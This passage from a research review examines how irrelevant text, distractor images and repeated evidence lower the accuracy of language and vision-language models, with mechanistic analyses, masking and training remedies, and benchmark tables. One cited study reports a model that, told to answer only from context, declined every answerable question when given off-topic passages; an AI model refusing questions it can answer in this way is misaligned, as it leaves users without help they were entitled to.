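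Raising a tiny probability a hundredfold rarely changes the answer. On questions about capital cities, the distracting word rose on average from about 1,757th to 38th in the model's ranking, but the right answer stayed first. Context on a related subject could even help. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but after a sentence about the language of Russia it gave "Spanish".

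Niu and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of heads whose removal would cancel the effect. For questions about capital cities, they found a set of 36 out of 1,024. With those heads switched off, the distracting word fell back to about 1,290th place, and scores on spelling correction and translation tests dropped by at most three points. But each kind of question had its own set, ranging from 30 to 110 heads, so they found no single group to switch off for all of them. They also tested only short factual prompts and did not use a retrieval benchmark.

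### Why the right answer loses support

*The Intrusion Pathway* asks why the right answer's own logit falls. Its running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is", with one sentence or word placed in front:

| Text placed before the prompt | Kind of context | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Gold | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Related | +1.8 |
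| Calculator. | Random word | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | Irrelevant | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Irrelevant, longer | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | False | −2.6 |

The sentence about simulations mentions no other capital, yet it lowers the score of "Berlin" nearly as much as the false statement does. The sentence about France helps because it gives an example of the kind of answer wanted. The effects are smaller when averaged over many facts. In four of five open models, a short unrelated sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5, and in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the logit by 0.5.

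The researchers followed the added words through the model and found that much of the reading works as it should:

1. Layers outside the attention heads attach related information to the vector for "Germany", and the sentence about computers leaves that information almost unchanged. They attach associated words to "Computers" as well.
2. Some heads copy words from the added sentence to the last token. When the researchers swapped the source word and held the attention weights fixed, the output of these heads shifted to the new word.
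3. Heads that look for an answer of the right kind, here a capital city, largely pass over unrelated text. They gave it about 1 percent of their attention, against 19 to 27 percent for a sentence that states the answer.

The harm shows up in another small group, which the study calls intrusion heads. To find them, the researchers multiplied the attention each head gave to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the right answer. They then split the output of each head $h$ into a part that comes from the irrelevant text, $P_h$, and a part that comes from everything else, $U_h$:

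$$o_h = P_h + U_h$$

The part from the irrelevant text, $P_h$, mostly promoted that text's own words and had almost no effect on the right answer, "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads took less from the words of the question. In GPT-2 XL, the support that 20 of these heads gave to the right answer dropped by 2.95 on the study's scale, and only 0.04 of the drop came from $P_h$. Their support for the distracting words rose by 7.08, and 5.22 of the rise came from $P_h$. When the researchers compared the irrelevant sentence with neutral filler of the same length, much of the loss for the right answer disappeared, so part of the harm comes from adding any text.

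These numbers come from a 2019 model, the one with the largest effect. In Llama-3.1-8B the same measure fell by only 0.06, so these heads can account for little of the 1.45 drop in that model's logit for the right answer.

### What masking ten heads restores and costs

The remedy is to stop the chosen heads from reading the context when they write to the last token. If a head gives a share $a_h$ of its attention to the context, masking changes its output from $P_h + U_h$ to

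$$\frac{U_h}{1 - a_h}$$

If a head placed a quarter of its attention on the context, masking the context multiplies its weight on everything else by 1.33. The mask therefore removes the added words and also restores some of the attention the question had lost.

The researchers chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1 percent of the total, using only simple factual prompts, and left out heads that fetch answers from useful text. They then masked the same heads in four other tasks with added distractors. The table shows the share of lost accuracy recovered. The last column is a diagnostic in which the researchers replaced the last token's vector, partway through the model, with the one from a run without distractors.

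| Task | Distractors | Ten heads masked (%) | Twenty heads masked (%) | Vector replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC, school arithmetic | Irrelevant quantities | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC, school arithmetic | One irrelevant sentence | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA, multi-hop questions | Unneeded Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA, medical questions | Unneeded abstracts | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
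| Average | | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

Masking 10 heads recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on average. Masking 20 recovered less, because the larger set includes heads that also fetch useful evidence. The last column suggests that almost all of the damage is in the last token's vector and can be reversed. However, no deployed system could use that method, because it needs a run with the distractors already removed.

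The results behind these averages are uneven. With eight unneeded paragraphs in HotpotQA, the mask raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 18 to 47 percent, compared with a clean score of 68 percent, but with four it made no difference. An appendix also gives a lower PubMedQA figure, 45 percent, for the conditions in which the researchers ran all three interventions.

Masking 20 selected heads does little harm when the context holds only gold evidence. It lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.075 to 0.189 for masking the heads that fetch answers. Mixed input is harder because the mask separates useful text from useless text no better than the heads do. When an irrelevant passage and a gold one came together, blocking both lowered the right answer's probability in three of the five models, and blocking only the irrelevant one requires knowing which it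 is. In Pythia, adding one abstract raised PubMedQA accuracy from 62 to 66 percent, but applying the mask lowered it to 57 percent.

All of this evidence comes from text-only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers say that multimodal systems need separate tests. The largest models in the main tests had about eight billion parameters, and applying the mask requires access to the model's internals.

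### Irrelevant text beside a picture

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, ran a comparable test on vision-language models. They asked yes/no questions about pictures and added a random passage from Wikipedia. They measured each answer by its margin $m$, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin with the passage, $m_c$, was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it, $m_0$:

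$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05 on questions about whether an object is present. The passage therefore nearly halved the model's confidence and pushed every answer towards "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 85 percent from the picture alone, its margin is 1.73. With the passage, the margin becomes $0.55 \times 1.73 - 1.05 = -0.10$, and the answer changes to "no". Under this formula, any "yes" with a probability below about 87 percent would change to "no".

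Most answers on that benchmark were more certain than that, so only 2.3 percent changed. The wording around the passage mattered more. When Wang and colleagues introduced it as a caption "possibly related to the image", the share of answers that changed on another benchmark rose from 4.3 to 42.0 percent for Qwen2-VL 7B. Retrieval systems usually present their passages as relevant, which is closer to the caption wording.

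Their explanation agrees with the findings on intrusion heads. Suppose the question and picture keep a share $\lambda$ of a head's attention and the passage takes the rest. The margin is then roughly

$$m_c \approx \lambda\, m_0 + (1 - \lambda)\, m_C$$

where $m_C$ is the margin that the passage would produce alone. Wang and colleagues describe this as an approximation that falls short of a full causal account. They also reversed the distortion by computing $(m_c - b)/a$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted on other questions. On the object questions, accuracy had fallen from 86.1 to 78.0 percent with a passage framed as possibly related, and the correction brought it back to 84.6. The correction adds no information about the picture, so the model must have kept most of what it saw and weighed it badly. It does, however, need numbers fitted in advance to the kind of text that will appear.

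### How distractor images reach the answer

Extra images could cause errors because the model looks at the wrong one, or because they interfere even when it looks at the right one. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Back to the Question*. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five visual benchmarks, each answerable from one picture, and added up to five other pictures. They used scene records or a vision-language model to reject most added pictures that could answer the question, and they kept the wording the same however many pictures they added. With five distractors, the three open models they tested, each with seven or eight billion parameters, lost an average of 13.3 points.

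When asked to pick out the right picture among five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL 7B succeeded in 82 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, while LLaVA-OneVision succeeded in 26 to 34 percent. Distractors still lowered Qwen's answer score by 13.1 points, and naming the right picture in the prompt recovered 2.3 of them. Removing the other pictures after a correct choice restored the full score, which also supports the case for filtering the evidence first.

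Length explains only part of the loss. Five plain black images the same size as the distractors lowered the three models' scores by 3.2 points, so about three quarters of the loss came from what the distractors showed.

Huynh and colleagues then traced how information from the images reaches the answer in Qwen2.5-VL. The last token, which produces the answer, gives more than 90 percent of its attention to text. The question's tokens do attend to the images, and in the middle layers the last token attends heavily to the question. The right image received 57 to 66 percent of the attention that the question's tokens gave to images when there was one distractor, but only 23 to 39 percent when there were five.

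To test whether this route causes errors, they blocked particular connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers. They counted how many of the 2,323 answers that distractors had made wrong became right, and how many of 4,118 answers that had stayed right became wrong.

| Connection blocked | Spoiled answers repaired (%) | Good answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From distractor images to everything | 56 | 5 |
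| From distractor images to text tokens | 47 | 5 |
| From all earlier input to each image | 10 | 57 |
| From distractor images to the last token only | 3 | 2 |

Blocking the path from distractor images to the text corrected nearly as many answers as cutting the distractors off completely. The earlier remedy in the third row, which stops images from mixing with each other, did more harm than good because information from the distractors could still reach the question. So an image of the wrong film poster may affect the answer by changing how the model represents the question. But in this test, just over half of the answers that the distractors had made wrong stayed wrong, and the last token may pick up distractor content in other layers.

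Blocking connections requires somebody to label the distractors, so Huynh and colleagues trained the model instead. Each training question appeared alone with its picture and again with one, two, four and eight distractors. The training error was

$$L = L_{CE} + \frac{\lambda}{4} \sum_{N \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N)$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual penalty for giving the right option a low probability, $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the second term, and $p_N$ is the model's distribution over the answer options with $N$ distractors. The KL divergence measures how far $p_N$ has moved from $p_0$, the answer without distractors. Suppose that $p_0$ gives the right option 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, and that distractors cut the right option to 0.4. If the lost 0.3 all goes to one wrong option, the divergence is 0.25. If it spreads evenly, the divergence is 0.18. The usual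 penalty is the same in both cases, so the new term adds pressure against being drawn to one particular wrong answer.

To score the models, Huynh and colleagues asked each question several times, rotating the options so that the right answer appeared in each position once. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered correctly every time.

| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | No distractors | Five distractors |
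|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.7 | 51.4 |
| Trained with distractors, usual penalty | 72.0 | 64.1 |
| Trained with distractors, KL term added | 74.8 | 67.0 |

Accuracy with five distractors rose by nearly 16 points, and accuracy on single pictures did not fall. Most of the gain, 12.7 points, came from including distractors in the training data, and the KL term added another 2.9. The KL term also prevented a loss on the MIMIC benchmark, where ordinary training had lowered counting accuracy, averaged over the distractor levels, from 64.1 to 56.4 percent. The trained model was still 7.8 points less accurate with five distractors than with none. Every question needed exactly one picture and most distractors were random, so the result does not cover WebQA questions that combine two pictures.

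### Training on irrelevant passages

Training a reader on bad evidence is an older idea. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) define a robust model as one that relevant passages help and irrelevant passages do not hurt. Llama-2 13B did not reliably meet either condition. When asked who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, it answered correctly from memory but wrongly after reading about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper.

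Yoran and colleagues examined 240 cases in which the model was right without retrieval and wrong with low-ranked or random passages, and judged that the passage had caused the error in 73 percent. On single-step questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77 percent of cases with low-ranked passages, but in only 37 percent of cases with random ones. The 77 percent figure fits Niu and colleagues' description of models copying from the context. The loss of support described in *The Intrusion Pathway* better fits the errors in which the wrong answer was not in the passage.

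Their first remedy added a check without changing the model. The model answered twice, with and without the passage, and a much smaller model judged whether the first answer followed from the passage. If it did not, the system used the answer given without the passage. The check stopped retrieval from lowering scores on any of the five benchmarks, but it gave up part of the gain where retrieval helped. About half of the cases in which the check rejected a helpful passage were plain mistakes by the small model. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was right but did not follow from the passage alone, partly because a model can combine a passage with knowledge from its training. A strict entailment test rejects such passages even when it works correctly.

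The second remedy was training. Yoran and colleagues took up to 1,000 questions from each of three of the benchmarks and paired each question, or each step of a multi-hop question, with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, in equal proportions. They compared the model trained on this mix with two other versions, one trained without passages and one trained only on top search results. The table gives the average lead, in points, of the model trained on the mix.

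| Passage at test time | Lead over training without passages | Lead over training on best results only |
|---|---|---|
| Best search result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random passage | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Mixing bad passages into the training data made the model more robust to random text and did not hurt its performance when the search worked. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions typed into Google, the trained 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.7 with the best search result, while a 70-billion-parameter model without this training scored at most 42.4.

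### Noise-injected training on WebQA and MultiModalQA

*MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* carries the idea over to pictures and tests it on the image questions of the two benchmarks. Besides its reranker, it trains the reader with two kinds of noise. The researchers added a hard negative to every WebQA question that needs only one picture, so that every training example had two. They also blurred each picture with random noise and compared the model's logits for every word of the correct answer with and without the blur:

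$$w = \text{logit}(y \mid \text{picture}, q) - \text{logit}(y \mid \text{blurred picture}, q)$$

Words with a larger $w$ count for more in training. In "The belly is white", the word "white" depends on the picture of the frog and "the" does not, so the model learns more from "white".

The reported gains are large. On MultiModalQA, a one-billion-parameter reader rose from 54.8 to 68.3 percent, against 69.1 with only the gold images. But the comparison appears to set the noise-trained reader against one with no training on the benchmark at all. An ablation on WebQA with the two-billion-parameter version separates the two effects:

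| Reader, with the same reranker and filter | One-picture questions | Two-picture questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on WebQA | 44.7 | 49.0 | 46.6 |
| Trained, without noise | 56.3 | 70.1 | 62.4 |
| Trained with both kinds of noise | 57.3 | 73.0 | 64.3 |
| Trained with both, gold images only | 60.7 | 73.6 | 66.4 |

Ordinary training accounts for about 16 of the 18 points, and the noise for under two. The noise helped slightly more on questions that need two pictures, which is evidence against the worry that a model trained on hard negatives will stop combining evidence. Retrieval in this study was also easy, because the researchers searched only 4,972 WebQA images and 384 MultiModalQA images.

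Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) criticize that search size in *Windsock is Dancing*, and searched 403,277 items for WebQA and 57,052 for MultiModalQA. Their training method, DANCE, needs no labels for gold evidence. For each question, the model answers once with retrieved text and once with retrieved images, then trains on whichever kind led to the worse answer, since those items are probably irrelevant. On WebQA this raised the F1 of Qwen2-VL 7B from 45.3 to 60.0. Training on the kind that led to the better answer raised it only to 53.4, so difficult examples seem to help.

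*Ask in Any Modality* (2025), a survey of multimodal retrieval, lists MORE, which adds irrelevant results during training, and RA-BLIP, which adds a denoising term to the training loss. Zhou and colleagues also propose a change to training that addresses captions that mislead vision-language models.

### Whether such training makes a model ignore useful evidence

A model could avoid being misled by distractors by ignoring everything it retrieves. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), this may happen when the model already knows the answers to most training questions, because training then strengthens its memory and teaches it to ignore the context. Yoran and colleagues came close to these conditions, since they kept only single-step questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly from memory. Their trained model still benefited from good search results.

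DANCE provides a more direct check, because its researchers ran Qwen2-VL 7B on WebQA both without retrieval and with the gold evidence:

| F1 on WebQA | No retrieval | Gold evidence | Gain from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0 | 50.1 | 6.1 |
| After training | 52.4 | 67.4 | 15.0 |

Training more than doubled the benefit of good evidence. A model that had learnt to disregard its input would have gained less from it, or nothing. Some of the improvement must come from learning the benchmark's style of answer, since the score rose by eight points even without retrieval, but that doesn't explain why the evidence became more useful. Training did reduce some general ability. On MME, a broad test of vision-language models, Qwen2-VL's cognition score fell from 484 to 436, while a LLaVA model's rose slightly.

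In the small-collection setting, Zhao, Shen and colleagues found that DANCE beat the noise-trained reader on questions needing one picture (67.0 to 57.1) but lost to it on multi-hop questions, which need several (73.7 to 76.2). DANCE trains on the material with which the model performed worst, and this may teach it to give too little weight to a second picture even when the question needs one.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* proposes to counter reliance on memory with counterfactual examples, in which the passage contradicts what the model remembers and the model must answer from the passage. But a model trained to follow any passage will also follow a false one. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) introduces TRACE, a training method that rewards correct answers and suppresses wrong candidates. It is meant to teach the model to use reliable passages, resist misleading or irrelevant ones and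 otherwise rely on memory. The researchers report answers that are more robust to misleading passages and less often incomplete. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) accounts for the risk of following false passages by testing a trained model on correct passages as well as on irrelevant, partly relevant, adversarial and self-contradictory ones.

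Instructions can cause the opposite failure without any training, making a model decline questions it could answer. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the researchers told a model to answer only from its context and gave it three accurate but off-topic passages in each of 147 runs. It declined every time, although it got 83.7 percent right with no context and a different instruction. Declining may be correct for a company that wants answers only from its own files. But the model also did about six points worse with ordinary search results than with none, mostly because it declined questions when the search had missed the answer. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory and "Not enough information" with the retrieved passages.

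## What extra evidence costs when the needed evidence is present

The failure on the Colin Kaepernick question could have come from the useless passages that were retrieved or from the absence of the passage naming his team. Scores for complete retrieval systems usually have the same ambiguity. In *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a system that fetches pictures with their Wikipedia text, and doubled the number of image-text pairs per search step from 10 to 20. On Encyclopedic-VQA, a benchmark about pictured plants, animals and landmarks, this raised the share of questions for which the search found the needed evidence from 67.3 to 72.8 percent, but accuracy went from 46.4 to 46.3 percent. Either the reader could not use the new evidence, or the new evidence helped and the other added pairs did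 about as much harm.

Only a test that gives the model the gold evidence in both runs, and adds extra evidence in one, can distinguish these explanations. If extra evidence misleads models, accuracy should fall in the run that includes it. If missing evidence is the main problem, accuracy should barely change. If the model reading the evidence is to blame, the result should depend mostly on which model is used.

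A fall in accuracy would still not show that the content of the added material did the harm, since any addition also makes the input longer. To separate the two, a researcher needs a third run with filler $F$, which is as long as the extra evidence $E$ but has no content that could mislead:

$$A(G) - A(G \cup E) = \underbrace{A(G) - A(G \cup F)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{A(G \cup F) - A(G \cup E)}_{\text{content}}$$

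A drop in score can also come from the position of the gold evidence, because added material may push it away from the question. In Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment, Llama2 scored about 23 points lower when random passages separated the gold passage from the question, a larger drop than most that researchers attribute to distractors.

### One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, largely avoided the problems of length and position by adding a single sentence, always immediately before the question. Their benchmark, GSM-IC, is the arithmetic set that *The Intrusion Pathway* later reused. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father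 was three times as old as Jessica, which does not change the answer of 24.

Shi and colleagues started from 100 school problems and filled in sentence templates to make 58,052 variants. They tested a sample of 4,000, mainly on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Results are given as percentages.

| How the model had to solve the problem | Original problems | With the added sentence | Problems solved in every variant |
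|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, after one solved example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| By splitting it into smaller problems | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| By writing a Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| Step by step, with no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |

The results in the last column look worse than they are because the sample has about 40 variants per problem. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 for only about 13 percent of the problems.

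With step-by-step solving, accuracy was 80.7 percent when the irrelevant sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1 percent when it was close to the topic of the problem. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was about a relative of someone in the problem than when it was about a stranger (68.3 against 76.6 percent). Since length and position hardly varied, these gaps are good evidence that resembling the problem makes irrelevant text more harmful.

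The total loss of about 23 points is less certain because Shi and colleagues chose the 100 problems from those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Some of those successes must have been lucky, so almost any change of wording would have lowered the score. Testing a harmless rewording of each problem would have measured this effect, but the benchmark has no such control.

The model could usually still solve the problems. At least one of 20 attempts was right for 99.7 percent of them, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 72.4 to 88.1 percent. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 percent. The same kind of instruction gained only 1.0 to 2.6 points on passages about football games, which naturally contain facts that the question does not need. School problems are an unusual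 setting because every sentence in them normally matters, whereas a reader has no reason to expect that of search results.

### Similar pictures and web pages beside the right text

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues chose Encyclopedic-VQA questions for which they had the exact section of text containing the answer, and gave that section to Qwen3-VL-8B in every run.

| What the reader received | Accuracy (%) | Points lost |
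|---|---|---|
| Gold text only | 86.6 | – |
| Gold text and 10 retrieved image-text pairs | 78.7 | 7.9 |
| The same, with text from a web search | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| Gold text, 20 retrieved pairs and web text | 64.3 | 22.3 |

Missing evidence cannot explain these losses, which are among the largest for a model this recent. Choi and colleagues attribute the first drop to pictures that look similar but show something else. Their test does not separate this effect from that of longer input, because it has no run with random pairs or neutral filler. The first ten pairs lowered the score by 7.9 points and the next ten by another 8.2, and this steady decline would fit either explanation. They also did not test the pictures without their text.

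The gold-only run may be an easier task. One question in the benchmark asks what a pictured sea star eats. A reader given only the section on the Pacific blood star can find the answer without recognising the animal, much as gold images gave GPT-4o a shortcut in Cai and colleagues' test. Once the input also contains sections on other sea stars, the reader has to identify the one in the picture. Part of the loss may therefore come from failing to recognise the animal. The loss is still real in practice, because retrieval leaves that identification to the reader.

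### Look-alike documents against random documents

Luo and colleagues designed MUDDLE to separate the effects of resemblance and length. They took 270 human-written questions about 85 long PDF documents, and kept only questions answerable from text or tables. Each question appears in five conditions: with its source document alone, and with that document plus two hard negatives, four hard negatives, two random documents or four random documents.

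To find hard negatives, they searched an academic index or the web for documents on the same subject as the source. Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to answer the question from each candidate's title and abstract, and they removed any candidate that led to the right answer. A person checked the rest. Distractors of both kinds have 10 to 40 pages. Three models answered the questions, and a fourth, GPT-5.4 nano, judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives all accuracies in percent.

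| What the model received | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone, as text | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two random documents added | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two hard negatives added | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random documents added | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four hard negatives added | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Source alone, as page images | 80.4 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| Source alone, as a PDF file | 80.4 | 77.8 | 66.7 |

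Longer input lowered the models' scores only slightly. Adding four random documents roughly tripled the median text length, from 116,000 characters to 362,000, and scores fell by 1.5 to 3.7 points.

Hard negatives lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 3.0 points more than random documents did when there were two, and by 4.1 points more when there were four. The difference was statistically significant across both sizes together (p = 0.016). The other models showed no clear pattern. Grok did slightly better with two hard negatives than with two random documents, but worse with four. Gemini did worse with two hard negatives than with two random documents, but better with four, scoring only 0.7 points below its score with the source alone.

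Luo and colleagues also compared inputs containing four hard negatives with inputs containing no distractors. The loss was significant for GPT-5 mini (5.6 points, p = 0.008) and Grok (6.2 points, p = 0.026). The hard negatives also made the input longer, so this comparison includes the effect of length.

These differences come from only a few questions. A gap of 3.0 points is 8 of the 270 questions, and 4.1 points is 11. Luo and colleagues ran each condition once, so they call the effect directional. The combined test for GPT-5 mini also uses every question twice, and the larger set of distractors contains the smaller one. If the test treated the results for the two set sizes as independent, the true p-value would be higher than 0.016.

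The inputs with hard negatives also contain more text than those with random documents, 11 percent more with two distractors and 6 percent more with four, although their page counts are similar or lower. The extra text can explain only a small part of the gap. GPT-5 mini's score fell 1.9 points when two more random documents added about 111,500 characters. At that rate, the 27,600 extra characters in the inputs with two hard negatives would lower its score by about half a point, while the gap is 3.0 points.

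Luo and colleagues inserted the source at a random position and kept that position the same for all three models. The position appears to differ between conditions, however, so for the same question the source may come early among the hard negatives and late among the random documents. This should average out over 270 questions, but it adds noise to a difference of 8 or 11 questions.

MUDDLE's baseline also contains extra evidence. The median source document has 28 pages, nearly all of them redundant for any one question, and the models got about a quarter of the questions wrong with no other document present. MUDDLE measures how much accuracy drops when distractors are added to a long document, and the drop may be larger when measured against the few needed sentences alone.

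Luo and colleagues used extracted text in all the runs with distractors. Page images of a source and four distractors often exceeded the providers' request limits, so the team tested page images and PDF files only with the source alone. The benchmark therefore does not show whether similar-looking pages cause more or fewer errors than similar text.

### Unrelated text beside a picture

Wang and colleagues tested the opposite combination, adding text when the gold evidence was a picture. The unrelated sentences they added had 13 to 30 words, so their length is unlikely to have caused any loss in accuracy. The table shows each model's average accuracy over four yes/no benchmarks with the picture alone, with the sentence added plainly, and with the sentence introduced as a possibly related caption.

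| Model | Picture alone | Unrelated sentence, neutral | Same sentence, "possibly related" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 80.4 | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 83.1 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 86.3 | 85.8 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 87.3 | 86.0 | 85.8 |

The neutral sentence lowered the scores of three of the four models by about one point or less. The new introduction lowered Qwen2-VL 7B's score by another 16 points but hardly affected InternVL3.

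Most of Qwen's errors were "no" answers to questions whose answer is yes. On MME, the broadest of the four benchmarks, the share of such questions it answered correctly fell from 90.6 percent to 21.1 percent when the supposed caption was added. The caption's introduction is itself misleading, because it presents an unrelated sentence as a possible description of the picture. A model that relies on that introduction has some reason to conclude that the caption and the picture disagree, and to answer "no".

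A control with LLaVA-1.5 supports this reading. On POPE, a benchmark about which objects a picture contains, the introduction followed by a passage changed 16.5 percent of the answers, and the introduction alone changed 13.5 percent. Most of the damage therefore came from the introduction's wording rather than the passage. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the main results report 2.3 percent of answers changed for the same model, benchmark and wording, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

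The same set of runs with LLaVA also tested position and length:

| Passage added | Answers changed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question, "possibly related" | 3.7 | 86.4 |
| After the question, "possibly related" | 16.5 | 78.2 |
| Before the question, neutral | 3.7 | 86.2 |
| After the question, neutral | 14.5 | 80.1 |

A passage placed before the question did not measurably lower accuracy, which was about 86 percent without any passage. Short, medium and long passages in that position changed 4.1, 3.7 and 4.2 percent of the answers. Material close to where the model starts its answer seems to affect the answer more, which would also explain why Llama2 did best with the gold passage next to the question.

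The losses were small in a setting closer to real retrieval. On A-OKVQA, where questions need outside knowledge as well as a picture, irrelevant retrieved text lowered the four models' scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points. Text that supported the answer raised their scores by 8.5 to 8.9 points.

### Added pictures

Pictures did more harm than unrelated text in the one test that also controlled for length. Huynh and colleagues found that five distractor pictures lowered the score by 13.3 points, and about three quarters of that drop came from what the pictures showed. One distractor picture lowered the score by 3.7 points and one black image by 0.9, so the picture's content again accounted for about three quarters of the drop.

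Losses varied widely between benchmarks. They were small on MIMIC's counting questions, where length accounted for a larger share of the loss. The largest losses were on CLEVR, whose images are computer drawings of simple shapes. With five distractors, the share of CLEVR questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in every order of the options fell from 70.7 to 36.4 percent. The distractors came from the same collection of drawings, so their style did not mark them as irrelevant.

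Ambiguous questions can account for only a small part of the harm, because naming the right picture in the prompt recovered little of the loss. The questions may have been ambiguous because Huynh and colleagues removed phrases such as "in the image" so that the wording would suit any number of pictures, which could leave a reader with six pictures unsure which one a question concerns.

### Repeating the right evidence

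Repeats of the gold evidence are common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined long visual documents in which the same fact appears on several pages. For about half of the questions about these documents, a five-page search result included both the gold page and another page stating the fact. In the 15-item inputs of an existing benchmark, MM-DocRAG, 47 of 196 questions had an item labelled as a distractor that supported the same fact as the gold evidence. Counting such items as distractors will understate the harm that real distractors do.

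Repeating the whole gold page does little harm. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave open models 2,391 questions people had typed into Google, with Wikipedia pages as evidence. The model received the gold page alone, five copies of it, or five retrieved pages that included at least one gold page. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes a run with no pages for comparison.

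| Reader | No page | Gold page | Five copies of the gold page | Five retrieved pages, gold included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 40.0 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 47.5 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 |

Five copies of the page did not lower the scores of Qwen or Llama, so neither repetition nor added length harmed these two models. Mistral's score fell by 4.0 points. With the other retrieved pages, scores were 4.4 to 6.9 points lower than with the copies. These pages sometimes contained the answer too, so the loss would be larger with pure distractors.

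This comparison does not control for the gold page's position. In one condition, copies of the gold page filled every position in the input. In the retrieved set, the gold page appeared where the search had ranked it, and Ross and colleagues put it fifth for the 39 percent of questions where the search had missed it. Some of the 4.4 to 6.9 points may therefore be due to position, but the experiment cannot show how many.

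The same group's later experiment with invented events gave a similar result for shorter documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.6 percent with one gold document and 72.1 percent with five copies of it, and Gemma 3 12B scored 68.9 and 68.2 percent. Only the three-billion-parameter Llama did significantly worse with five copies, by 3.3 points. The one-billion-parameter Llama gained about 3.5 points with two or three copies but lost the gain with more.

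Documents of different genres did help in that experiment, and five of them raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points. To check whether the added documents just stated the answer more plainly, Ross and colleagues kept only questions for which no document contained the answer's exact words or a close match. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy still rose from 41.7 to 64.7 percent. Apparently, a model that fails with one version of a fact can succeed when given another, but not when the other is a language model's paraphrase, which keeps the content and order of the original. Consistent with this, when given a single gold document, the four models answered 80.4 percent of questions correctly from encyclopedia-style articles but only 53.2 percent from social media posts.

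Both experiments used questions that one document can answer. Multi-hop questions need more than one piece of evidence, and extra copies of one piece might draw the model's attention away from the others. *CUE-R* (2026) comes closest to testing this, with 60 HotpotQA questions and Qwen3 8B. The model answered 58.3 percent correctly with the original passages. With a copied passage, it answered 56.7 percent correctly when the copy came first or last, and 58.3 percent when it directly followed the original. The difference is one question, so the test rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. The copy changed which passages the model relied on, even when the answer stayed the same.

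Repetition may be more harmful when sources disagree. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrased copies of a claim changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents did. They also cite evidence that exact copies swayed models given contradictory sources. Copies of a false or irrelevant claim could therefore do harm that copies of the gold evidence do not. All of these accuracy tests used text, and none repeated a picture.

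### Why the losses differ so much

The reported losses range from zero to more than 20 points because the tests differ in several ways. The table compares pairs of results that differ mainly in one way. Losses are in points, relative to a run without the added material.

| What changed | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Content of five added images | 3.2 (black) | 13.3 (real pictures) |
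| Topic of one sentence in GSM-IC | 14.3 (off topic) | 31.9 (on topic) |
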